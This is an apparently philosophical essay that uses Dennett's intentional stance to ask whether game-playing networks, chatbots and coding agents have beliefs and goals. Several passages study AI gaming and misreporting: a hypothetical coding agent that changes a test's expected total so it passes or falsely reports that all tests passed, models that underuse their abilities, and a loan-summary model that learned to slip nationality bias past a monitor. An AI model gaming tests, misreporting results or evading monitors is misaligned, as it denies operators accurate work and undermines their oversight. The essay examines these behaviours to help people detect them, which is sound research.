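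The heuristics reading is compatible with the claim that Othello-GPT has information about the board, though it is sometimes taken as a rival. Dennett wanted an explanation in which no part needs to understand the whole, and a neuron that responds to three squares is such a part. The reading would undermine the claim if each rule led directly to a move, with no shared record of the board in between. The interventions count against that, because editing one square changed the network's predictions in the way the rules of Othello require. They don't show that the network's method is exact, and its occasional illegal moves may come from rare positions where the heuristics fail.

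*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer fairly accurately with short rules about the board. The researchers then switched off the neurons that detect one of the patterns that make a move to a given square legal. For squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, and in 0.76% of positions where a different pattern did. So the neurons behave roughly as their rules describe, but in most positions something else keeps the move's probability up.

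Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, report that seven other language models trained on the game also recovered the layout of the board. To separate the board from the rules, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on a mixture of ordinary Othello and variants of it, including one in which only the two outermost trapped discs change colour. The games shared a representation of the board, so directions found for editing the board in one game worked nearly as well in the other. Some openings are legal in both games but lead to different boards. Chawla and colleagues could make the network apply either game's rules to such an opening by altering its middle layers, and a matched control edit didn't have this effect. This is fairly direct evidence that a system can represent the constraints separately from the state of affairs.

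Networks may also have information that a move is illegal and still make it. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% by the 58th move. They fed the network games containing an illegal move and trained linear probes on its activations. The probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and identify why a move was illegal: the square was occupied, the disc trapped nothing, or it was the wrong player's turn. Cao and colleagues left interventions for future work, so the network may store this information without using it.

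### What competence guarantees

Researchers can't always access a system's activations. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that a sufficiently competent agent's behaviour is enough to recover information about its environment. They define a world model as a set of probabilities for what each action will lead to in each state.

Suppose a robot often has to push a door that sometimes sticks, and a judge wants to know how often the door opens. She offers the robot a choice of two tasks. Both involve pushing the door a hundred times, but one requires it to open more than sixty times and the other requires it to open sixty times or fewer. A robot that is good at completing tasks will pick the one it is more likely to complete. The judge can change the number sixty and see where the robot switches tasks. This lets her estimate the door's probability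 of opening without touching it herself.

The theorem limits the error of such estimates. If P is the true probability that an action has a certain result, and P̂ is the estimate from the agent's choices, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the number of steps in the longest tasks the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. For a door that opens half the time, the estimate from a perfect agent that can handle 51 steps is off by at most 0.1. If the agent succeeds only half as often as it could, the limit rises to 0.14, but it drops to 0.014 if that same agent can handle 5,001 steps. For an event that happens 1% of the time, the estimate from a perfect agent that can handle 51 steps could be off by 0.02, twice the true probability, so even a very competent agent may have little information about rare events.

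The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. The agent must also see the whole state, choose without randomness and be competent at a suitable range of tasks, including some with more than one step. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent is perfect only at immediate goals, its behaviour needn't reveal anything about these probabilities. They relaxed the competence assumption in a simulation with 20 states. Every agent failed completely at some tasks, but the average error in the probabilities recovered from the agents' behaviour still fell as they learned to handle longer tasks. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues that the result also holds for agents that see only part of their environment.

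In Dennett's terms, the original theorem is mainly about constraints, because it concerns what actions can achieve. It assumes the agent has information about the present state, and it takes the goals as given because the judge chooses the tasks. Gergely's infants made the same kind of inference when they worked out one of three elements from the other two.

The theorem also recovers the real environment, whereas the criterion allows for false information. Richens and colleagues point out that a judge could instead assume that the agent acts competently given its own picture of the world, and so recover that picture. But this assumes that the agent has such a picture. They also stress that they have proved only that a world model is encoded in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent plans with it. A robot version of Block's machine, with a sensible movement listed for every task and situation,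 would satisfy the theorem as well as any other agent.

### A taxi that loses its place

A system that performs one narrow task accurately may have much less information than the theorem would require. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each a thousand discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, without keeping a record of the game, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

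Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer sequences. If two different sequences lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both, which they call compression. If two sequences lead to different states, the model should allow the continuations that distinguish them. They applied these tests to models trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models' next turns were legal nearly 100% of the time, and they often found the shortest route. But they did badly on the tests, and the street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from their outputs contained impossible streets and nonexistent flyovers. The models also broke down when forced to take detours. Cao and colleagues report that an Othello network trained on championship games failed similarly, while one trained on random games treated different move sequences that led to the same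 board as the same state.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside one of the taxi models, trained on random walks, and found evidence that it does know the streets. Their probes could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They could also "teleport" the taxi by editing its represented position to an intersection next to its destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the model then turned towards the destination in at least one ride. To test the streets, they inserted the representation of an intersection, fed the model a turn and checked which intersection's representation grew most. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of streets.

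Beckmann and colleagues found that the model has a good map but sometimes gets the taxi's position on it wrong. It represents 4,516 intersections in a small part of its activations, so their representations overlap. The signal for the true position weakens when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination, which happens in only 0.1% of the model's training. The representation of a different intersection can then become the most active, and the model may make a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. Removing the interference cut the probability of illegal turns by 63% to 90% in the main types of failure. Many position errors are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations.

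The compression test is misleading here. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes to the same intersection, and the model had the right position at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The continuations were hard because they took the taxi into unfamiliar situations. When Beckmann and colleagues moved the destination further away without changing the routes, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167.

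A judge would say the model has roughly the right constraints but sometimes has false information about the state of affairs, like the chess computer that represents a rook on d8 when there is none. The judge should therefore expect mistakes to be more common late in long rides, whereas she would expect them equally everywhere if the model didn't know the streets. But this analysis doesn't show that the models trained on shortest routes have equally good maps.

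### Looking for the goal

Researchers have much less internal evidence about goals. They can check a probe for the board against the real board, but they have no agreed record of a network's goals against which to check a probe for goals.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to get round this by controlling how the systems came about. They count a policy as more goal-directed if it is more likely to come from optimising a reward than from choosing at random. An alternative version uses a reward that only a few situations provide, since optimising that usually takes foresight. In small simulated environments, they trained a classifier to tell which source a policy came from. If it gives an 80% probability to the more goal-directed source, and both sources were equally common, the policy's score is 0.8/0.2, or 4. The most useful clue was whether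 the policy stayed where it was, which goal-directed policies did less often.

Xu and Rivera then fine-tuned copies of the language model Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems. For some copies, training scored only one randomly chosen fragment of each text, and for others it scored every fragment. A classifier trained on the activations could tell the two kinds apart, even when they had been fine-tuned on a different set of problems, and it placed copies scored on ten fragments in between. Xu and Rivera describe this as preliminary evidence that goal-directedness can be measured in language models. However, scoring one fragment of a text is only loosely similar to rewarding a distant goal. The classifier may have learned to detect a trace of this kind of training, and it doesn't identify a model's goal, even coarsely.

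Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the chess network Leela represents the best future moves in some positions and relies on those representations to choose its next move. Unlike a network that only lists legal moves, Leela plays strong chess, and it seems to choose some moves for what they will make possible later. One would expect this from a system that wanted to win, although a future move isn't itself a goal.

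The taxi model is the clearest example. Beckmann and colleagues sorted rides into 16 groups by the direction of the destination and used the differences in activations to find what they call a goal compass. When they held the compass at a chosen direction, the taxi went that way for the next twelve moves, with a typical deviation of about 18 degrees. The taxi still made legal turns after they removed the compass, but it rarely reached distant destinations.

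The compass is less clearly a goal. A taxi that wants to reach its destination and falsely believes it lies to the north will also go north, so holding the compass at north might have changed the model's information rather than its goal. Another finding is closer to the weight of a goal. The model usually wanders, as random walks do, but Beckmann and colleagues could take it from extreme wandering to following the shortest path by adjusting a single direction in its activations. Adjusting this direction works much like changing β in MacDermott and colleagues' measure, which represents how consistently a system pursues its goal. An experimenter could combine the two by putting the real destination to the south, holding the compass at north, and seeing what happens when the taxi reaches the northern edge of the map. She would learn more if she could also find where the model stores the destination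 and change that alone.

### When a representation counts as a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like. *Accuracy* means the representation is generally right about things the model is in a position to know. *Coherence* means its contents fit together, so a model that represents a claim as very likely doesn't also represent the claim's denial as very likely. *Uniformity* means the model represents truth in the same way across subjects. *Use* means the representation affects what the model does. They designed these conditions for language models, but the game networks illustrate how they work.

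Othello-GPT's representation of the board does well on accuracy and use. Coherence is harder to establish because the researchers' methods can impose it. Li and colleagues' probe forces each square's probabilities for empty, black and white to add up to one, so that total isn't evidence that the network's representation is coherent. Uniformity hardly applies to a network that represents only one subject, though Chawla and colleagues' shared board is a modest example, since the same representation works in more than one game.

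When the taxi model represents the wrong intersection, the false representation still guides its next turn. Requiring accuracy every time would rule out false beliefs, so the accuracy condition has to apply to the model's record as a whole. The model's use of the false representation is then a reason to call it a mistaken belief instead of noise. But a representation that was almost always wrong could also affect behaviour, and it would be hard to say what it was about.

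David Chalmers (2025) sets a more ambitious aim in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, which is to describe AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that the shop is shut or wanting it to be shut. He proposes "thought logging", or building a system that records all of an AI's relevant attitudes as they change. Much existing work finds that a concept such as "shop" or "shut" is active. A thought log would also have to record how the concepts combine and whether the system believes the resulting proposition, wants it to be true or is merely considering it.

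For the taxi model, a log might record at move 70 that the model takes itself to be at a certain corner, wants to get to another and expects a left turn to be legal. An observer who knew the taxi's real location could predict the illegal turn. Researchers can already produce a rough version of the first entry. For the second, they would have to determine whether the compass represents what the model wants or where it takes its destination to be. Each entry would also be a loan in Dennett's sense, so they would need to find which part of the network uses the represented corner to produce a move. Beckmann and colleagues have found part of this mechanism, in which the active intersection raises the probability of the turns that are legal there.

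## Applying the criterion to language models and AI agents

The taxi model has one job, so it is clear whose position the active intersection represents. With a chatbot, the judge must first decide whether she is ascribing constraints, information and goals to the trained model or to a character it is playing. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a ship's captain in 1805 and then asks who invented the telephone. If the judge ascribes information to the captain, she will predict a puzzled reply, because telephones didn't exist yet, but if she ascribes it to the trained model, she will predict the name of an inventor. The puzzled reply is more likely during the game, and the inventor's name is more likely once the user says the game is over.

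### The model, the conversation and the character

One candidate for the system is the trained model itself, meaning the weights, a list of numbers that a company can copy to thousands of computers. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, rejects this option because abstract things have no causal power of their own. He takes the system to be a physical copy of the model running on a server, but allows that there may be a case for something narrower, such as the short-lived activity that one chat session creates in that copy.

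Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we are talking to a virtual entity bound to a thread of conversation and its memory. This fits how a judge has to track information when predicting a model's replies. If a user mentions that the shop is shut, the remark goes into the prompt for every later reply in that conversation, whichever server produces it, but it doesn't reach another user on the same server. The judge therefore needs a separate list of information for each conversation, although some entries, such as the capital of France, come from the weights and appear on every list.

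Chalmers calls these entities quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. The prefix leaves open whether the beliefs are real, as Dennett's term "Intentional whatnots" did in 1971. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that even ELIZA could have a quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, though ELIZA seems to differ from a modern language model in more than degree. The judge can answer part of this objection by checking whether another description predicts the system better than the desire does. A short list of key words and stock questions does so for ELIZA, and nobody has such a list for a language model. But Congdon also thinks philosophers must eventually determine whether a model has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs, and better predictions may not settle that.

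Murray Shanahan describes language models as role-playing a distribution of characters at once, so a conversation may not contain one definite character either. If the prompt contains only a greeting, running the model twice may produce a patient teacher one time and a bored clerk the other. Early in a conversation, the judge may do better to spread her predictions over several sets of goals than to pick one.

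The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the companion people seem to meet in a chatbot is an illusion. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, quote his argument that ten replies might come from ten copies of a model in ten data centres, connected only by the text of the conversation. They answer that copies of the same model have the same dispositions, so changing servers is unlike changing doctors, where the new doctor inherits only the notes. They accept that this doesn't help if a company sends easy questions to a smaller model. Their main reply is that the character is a pattern in the exchange between user and model, as each predicts the other, and was never inside any of the copies. If ascribing beliefs and desires to the character is the efficient way to predict the conversation, an interpretationist has reason to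 say that it has them.

Keeling and Street don't think every character has a mind. They imagine a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard. We can predict that the Queen will snap at Cadenza when he speaks out of turn. But an explanation that mentions only the players is simpler, and it is more robust because it also covers what happens when Roberta has to catch a train. They therefore deny that the Queen has a mind. They think chatbot characters are different, but the captain from 1805 looks rather like the Queen. If the chatbot drops the part as soon as the user describes a real emergency, the judge needs to ascribe a goal to whatever was playing the captain. A character that persisted whatever the user said would be a better example for Keeling and Street.

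For an agent that carries out tasks, it is usually most useful to apply the criterion to the whole program at work on one task, including its model, prompt and tools. An operator supervises this program, and the permissions belong to it rather than to the model's weights.

### A coding agent and a failing test

Suppose an operator asks a coding agent to repair a program that calculates a shop's bills, and tells it not to change the tests. One test checks that a £100 order with a 10% discount comes to £90, but the program adds the discount instead of subtracting it and gives £110.

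The agent's permissions are constraints, like the walls of a maze. If it can't reach the internet, no goal will lead it to download a finished program. But the agent can break the instruction about the tests, as a player can break a rule of chess. A judge who lists that instruction as a fixed constraint rules out the behaviour that most worries the operator. It is safer to list the instruction as part of the agent's information, and to treat following it as a goal whose weight may be large, small or zero.

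The agent's information also includes whatever its weights supply about programming, along with the files it has opened and the test output, which are in its prompt. Like the sheik's encyclopedia, a file it hasn't opened doesn't count. The agent may not epistemically possess everything in its prompt either, since the model may not use a line in the middle of a long file. The judge should check whether that line affects what the agent does next.

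She then considers three hypotheses about the agent's behavior. Its goal may be to produce a program that bills correctly, or it may be to make the tests pass, with little weight given to the instruction. The third hypothesis, which mentions no goal, is that the agent edits whichever file is named in the error message. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts.

| Situation | Wants correct bills | Wants the tests to pass | Edits the file the message names |
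|---|---|---|---|
| The message names the billing file | Corrects the billing file | Corrects the billing file | Edits the billing file |
| The message wrongly names the printing file | Finds nothing wrong there, then corrects the billing file | Finds nothing wrong there, then corrects the billing file | Edits the printing file |
| The agent can't edit the billing file | Reports that it can't make the repair | Changes the expected total to £110 | Tries to edit the billing file and fails |
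| The agent can't edit the tests | Corrects the calculation for every order | Corrects it, or makes the program return £90 for this order only | Edits the billing file |

The ordinary case doesn't distinguish between the three hypotheses. The misleading message changes the agent's information, which distinguishes the simple rule from the two goals. Locking the billing file changes the constraints, which distinguishes the two goals from each other. When only the tests are locked, the judge may also need to try a £200 order, which should come to £180, to find out whether the agent has corrected the calculation or only supplied the answer the test expects.

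The operator can also change the goal by asking only for an explanation of why the test fails. An agent that takes its goals from its instructions should then read the files and edit nothing. If it repairs the program anyway, it may have misunderstood the request or have a goal that the operator didn't give it.

Changing the expected total to £110 would count heavily against the claim that the agent wants correct bills, but the judge has to consider what the agent had read. If a note in the project folder says that the shop has replaced the discount with a 10% service charge, then £110 is correct and the test is out of date. An agent that had read the note and wanted correct bills would have a reason to change the test, or at least to tell the operator. The judge should therefore record which files the agent opened before each edit.

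She should also allow for occasional mistakes. Suppose that, with the billing file locked, she expects an agent that wants correct bills to change the test in 5% of runs, and an agent that only wants a pass to change it in 80%. One such edit multiplies the odds that the agent only wants a pass by 16. A run without one multiplies the odds that it wants correct bills by 4.75 (0.95/0.2), and three independent runs without one multiply them by about 107.

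### Whether an agent's goals are stable enough

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, find it natural to describe coding agents as having beliefs, desires and intentions. An agent divides a large task into parts, often writes out a plan, and tries again when the plan fails. An interpretationist can therefore say that it believes things about the code, wants to meet the user's specification and intends to follow its current plan. But Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have desires. They find strong evidence that the models represent the world, and much less evidence that they have the stable dispositions to act that desires require.

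They argue for representation by taking the main philosophical theories one at a time. They say language models have internal states that carry information, affect the output, take part in sensible reasoning and mirror the structure of what they represent. Training also selected these states, which gives them the kind of history that Millikan's account requires. Their examples include Othello-GPT and a network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, in which sums start again from zero at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. The network first memorised its training examples, getting all of them right but doing badly on new sums. With much more training, it learned a general method and then lost the parts that had done the memorising.

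Goldstein and Levinstein also consider an argument based on the philosopher Grace Helton's view that a system has a belief only if it can change that belief in response to strong counter-evidence. A model's weights stay fixed after training, so it might seem unable to do this. They reply that models can still learn from the prompt. The coding agent, for example, can read a new test result and give up its first explanation of the fault, though it won't retain the correction in its weights.

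The case for desires is weaker. Some of the evidence comes from economic games. In one, a proposer offers to split some money and a responder accepts or refuses. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a finding that an early version of ChatGPT tended to make higher offers if it had previously played the responder. This suggests that it adjusted to the other player's position, but they don't think such results are decisive. They also raise three worries about agents.

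One objection is that an agent's goals come from the user's prompt, so the desires we ascribe may be "parasitic on explicit instructions". If so, the judge should expect them to disappear when the instructions do. But an employee's goals at work also come largely from somebody else, and they still help us predict what the employee will do. The agent also adopts smaller goals that the user never mentioned, such as finding out what the printing file does. A sceptic can reply that these are only means to the user's end. To answer the sceptic, the judge needs to find behaviour that depends on a goal the prompt didn't supply, such as persistently making repairs when the operator has asked only for explanations.

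Whether an agent builds up lasting beliefs or starts each session with no memory of earlier ones depends on the program around the model. The characters in the Smallville simulation of 2023 had growing files of memories, and a coding agent could keep notes and read them at the start of its next session. A judge can test a particular agent by telling it on Monday that the shop no longer accepts cheques, then giving it a new task on Tuesday that depends on this fact. An agent that fails might still have beliefs that last for the length of a task, which is enough to predict how it will carry out that task.

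The remaining worry is that an agent's goals may not be coherent. Goldstein and Levinstein report Raphaël Millière's argument that current training methods produce shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt. The pretraining text, fine-tuning, the developer's standing instructions and the user's request all influence the agent at once, with no clear ranking among them. Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to ascribing beliefs and desires to language models. If slightly rewording the prompt changes what a model does, it is hard to say that the model was pursuing one goal by various means.

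They suggest two possible replies. Each session might produce a different agent, so that one wants to write poetry and another wants to win at chess. This fits Chalmers's view about what we are talking to, but it leaves the judge with less evidence, because a short session, like one of McCarthy's short coded messages, may fit several interpretations. Alternatively, the model might have a single underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people because it doesn't always say what it believes. That could explain almost anything the model said after the fact, so the judge would have to say beforehand what would please each user.

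An agent with a stable goal can still respond to changes in wording. If the operator writes "quickly" instead of "carefully", the agent has different information about what the operator wants and should behave differently. It is more worrying if the agent leaves the tests alone when the instruction comes first in the prompt and edits them when it comes last. A judge could reword the request in twenty ways that keep its meaning and count how often the agent's choice changes.

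Worden (2026) is more pessimistic in *AI and World Models*. He imagines a multiplying machine that looks up its answers in a huge table of unknown origin. If it passes 120 tests, we know only that it gets those 120 products right. He thinks neural networks are in the same position, because any theory of how one works would be a list of billions of weights, and a small change in the prompt might always produce a dangerous result. Dennett would say we have another theory of the agent, "It wants correct bills", which is short enough to test on cases nobody has tried. But successful tests can only make that theory more probable, so an operator who can easily lock the test files should still do so.

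### Whether the agent is unwilling or unable

When an agent leaves a bill wrong, it may not have tried hard enough, or it may not know how to correct it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations. They define goal-directedness as a propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

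GD = (A − R) / (C − R)

A is the model's average result, R is the average result of acting at random, and C is the average result the model would get by fully using its abilities. Suppose random choices produce a tower 15 cm high, the model builds one of 17 cm, and its abilities would allow 18 cm. Its score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 2/3. A model with poor abilities can score 1 by fully using them, whereas under MEG a clumsy mouse and a half-hearted one would both score low.

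To estimate C, Everitt and colleagues tested the necessary abilities separately. In one task, the model had to build the highest tower it could from two of the available blocks, which were between 5 and 10 cm high. It could measure each block as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10%. In a separate task, it only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers then ran 10,000 simulations of how high the tower would be if the model estimated every height as accurately as in the separate task and used the two blocks that seemed highest.

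Averaging repeated measurements greatly reduces error. If two blocks are 8 and 8.5 cm high, measuring each once will put them in the wrong order about a third of the time. Averaging 16 measurements of each reduces this to about 4%.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task for three, four and five blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, taller than any block could be.

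Other tasks asked the models to divide the blocks into two towers of roughly equal height. In one version, they also had to build the towers while the environment replaced a fifth of their actions with random ones and sometimes inserted passages from Wikipedia. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building specified towers, but no better than the others when it also had to plan them. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks, which suggests the score measures something about the model and not only about the task.

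Prompt length alone can also make models do worse. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so prompt length wasn't the full explanation. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when encouraged to "really go for it" and worse ones when told its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

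These scores are a poor guide to the agents of late 2026, though the method could be applied to them. Everitt and colleagues couldn't reliably test even the reasoning models of early 2025, because those models often invented the environment's responses. The method also assumes that a model can work out how to combine the separate abilities. The run logs suggest that the models nearly always could, although they needed a hint that their first arrangement of the blocks might not be the best.

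A low score doesn't show that a model lacks goals, because the experiments measured only how well it pursued the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained models to keep their answers short and finish tasks promptly. A model trained this way could rationally stop measuring early, and a judge could predict this by giving those goals some weight. Adding a command that takes 16 measurements at once could test this explanation, because a model that was only trying to be brief should use it. The explanation would also partly answer the worry about borrowed goals, since a preference for brevity would come from training and not from the user's request.

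### How many beliefs and goals to ascribe

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from everyday observations, such as ChatGPT answering questions and making suggestions, and infer that anything with these abilities also has beliefs and desires. They reason that to answer a question about the capital of France, for example, a speaker has to understand the question and have some view about the answer.

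Cappelen and Dever also reject some common reasons for denying that language models have minds. They compare the claim that a model is just autocomplete to saying that a hundred-dollar bill has no value because it is just dyed linen and cotton. They answer the objection that models make bizarre mistakes by replying that children give irrelevant answers and adults remember events that never happened, but nobody concludes that these people have no minds.

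These are good replies to people who think the matter is obvious, but they don't show that the ascription is correct. Block's machine also answers questions and makes suggestions, so those abilities don't reveal whether a system uses more than a list to produce them. A mistake doesn't prove that a system has no mind, but under Dennett's criterion, if an agent made so many mistakes that the judge could predict it no better from its goals than from a simple rule, she would have no reason to ascribe the goals.

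Frankish ascribes much less, even though he deliberately adopts a theory that is generous to language models. He argues that only the intentional stance lets us predict a chatbot's particular answers. In an informal experiment, he asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac got married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. He then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day. It said no, as we would predict if we assumed it believed the wedding was in Berdychiv. However, the first answer was already in the prompt by then, so the model might only have been staying consistent with the text. Asking about Rome in a new conversation would better test whether the belief comes from the weights.

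Frankish nevertheless concludes that chatbots have only a limited range of mental states and perform only one type of intentional action. Dennett's advice not to ascribe more than prediction requires supports this conclusion. If a chatbot says it loves walking by the sea, we can predict the remark by supposing that it wants to give a suitable reply. Supposing that it also wants to go for a walk adds nothing, because the chatbot never does anything else to act on that desire. We may need to ascribe richer goals to a coding agent. Whether it edits the billing file or the test depends on the state of the code and on its permissions, and we can't predict which it will choose just by supposing that it wants to give a suitable reply.

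### Deceptive intent and role play

Researchers who study deception also need to ascribe beliefs and goals, because a false report is deceptive only if the agent has the right ones. Some hope to build a detector that recognises deceptive intent, perhaps from a model's activations. To test it, they need examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks such examples. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome.

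A strategy is often hard to distinguish from a habit. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe that it needs to go, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door open. Continuing to whine at a clearly sceptical owner suggests a habit. The same problem arises for a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice.

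Smith and colleagues' most difficult example is a model that summarised loan applications for another copy of itself, which then decided whether to approve them. The training rewarded the model for favouring some nationalities, but a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have been planning to conceal its bias, or it might have acquired a habit of describing some nationalities more harshly. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the training was so narrow, but they say confirming this would take further investigation.

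For the coding agent, the judge can vary what the operator will find out. If the agent reports that every test passed when two failed, it may be trying to mislead the operator, or it may just have a habit of ending with good news. An agent trying to mislead has less reason to make the false report once it has read that the operator will see the full test results, while a habit should continue regardless. People already have to draw such conclusions about real incidents. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, inferred a motive from the behaviour of a group of agents.

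Role play makes it harder to label a model's responses as deceptive. Developers usually train chatbots to be honest assistants, so researchers often put a model in a fictional scenario to get it to deceive. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether the model then intends to deceive anyone or is only following an instruction to play a liar. When a chatbot plays a captain from 1805, the captain may lie to a customs officer without the chatbot trying to make the user believe anything false. A detector tested only on such examples might be recognising fiction rather than deception.

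A prompt can also change what a model takes to be true. Suppose a model says in one conversation that a bridge is open and in another that it is closed. If the second prompt included a report of an accident on the bridge, both statements could be honest, even though researchers might label one a lie. Chalmers's view makes this easier to accept, because on that view the two conversations involve different quasi-agents with different information.

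Some researchers avoid the question of intent by looking for any statement the model believes to be false. They don't have to identify a goal, but they still have to identify a belief. Others rely on the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for the models of 2025 but doubt it will always be enough. They recommend testing a model in many closely related situations that vary what it is likely to believe, and measuring how its actions change. They also warn that, in the worst case, what a current model believes and wants may be underdetermined, so no label would be correct.

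### Counterfeit people

Most people don't run tests before ascribing beliefs to a chatbot. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) observes that many feel compelled to treat language models as if they had inner lives like ours. Dennett came to see this as a danger. *Counterfeit digital persons* (Schliesser, 2023) quotes an essay in which Dennett compares AI systems that can pass for people to counterfeit money, which undermines the trust a society depends on. He writes that our inclination to take the intentional stance towards anything that talks sensibly is "almost impossible to resist, even for experts".

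Dennett's criterion doesn't depend on whether people feel inclined to ascribe beliefs and desires. Schliesser says that being an intentional system doesn't make something a person, and he regards personhood as a moral or legal status. He thinks the danger comes from systems that companies design so that users will automatically treat them as persons.

A persuasive conversation is weak evidence that a chatbot has goals that also guide its other behaviour, because training could produce such a conversation whether or not it has them. A chatbot trained to talk like someone with hopes and opinions might, for example, be persuasive 95% of the time if it has such goals and 90% of the time if it doesn't. One persuasive conversation would then multiply the odds that it has them by only about 1.06. Ten, treated as independent, would multiply the odds by about 1.7, which is less than the factor from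 one run of the coding agent with the billing file locked.

A chatbot's statements about its own goals have the same weakness. Dennett thought a sincere declaration was the best evidence of what somebody wants, but a model trained on human writing can produce declarations of every kind, and the judge has no independent reason to think them sincere. These declarations are more useful when they imply behavior she can check. If the coding agent says it would rather report a failure than change a test, she can lock the billing file and see what it does.
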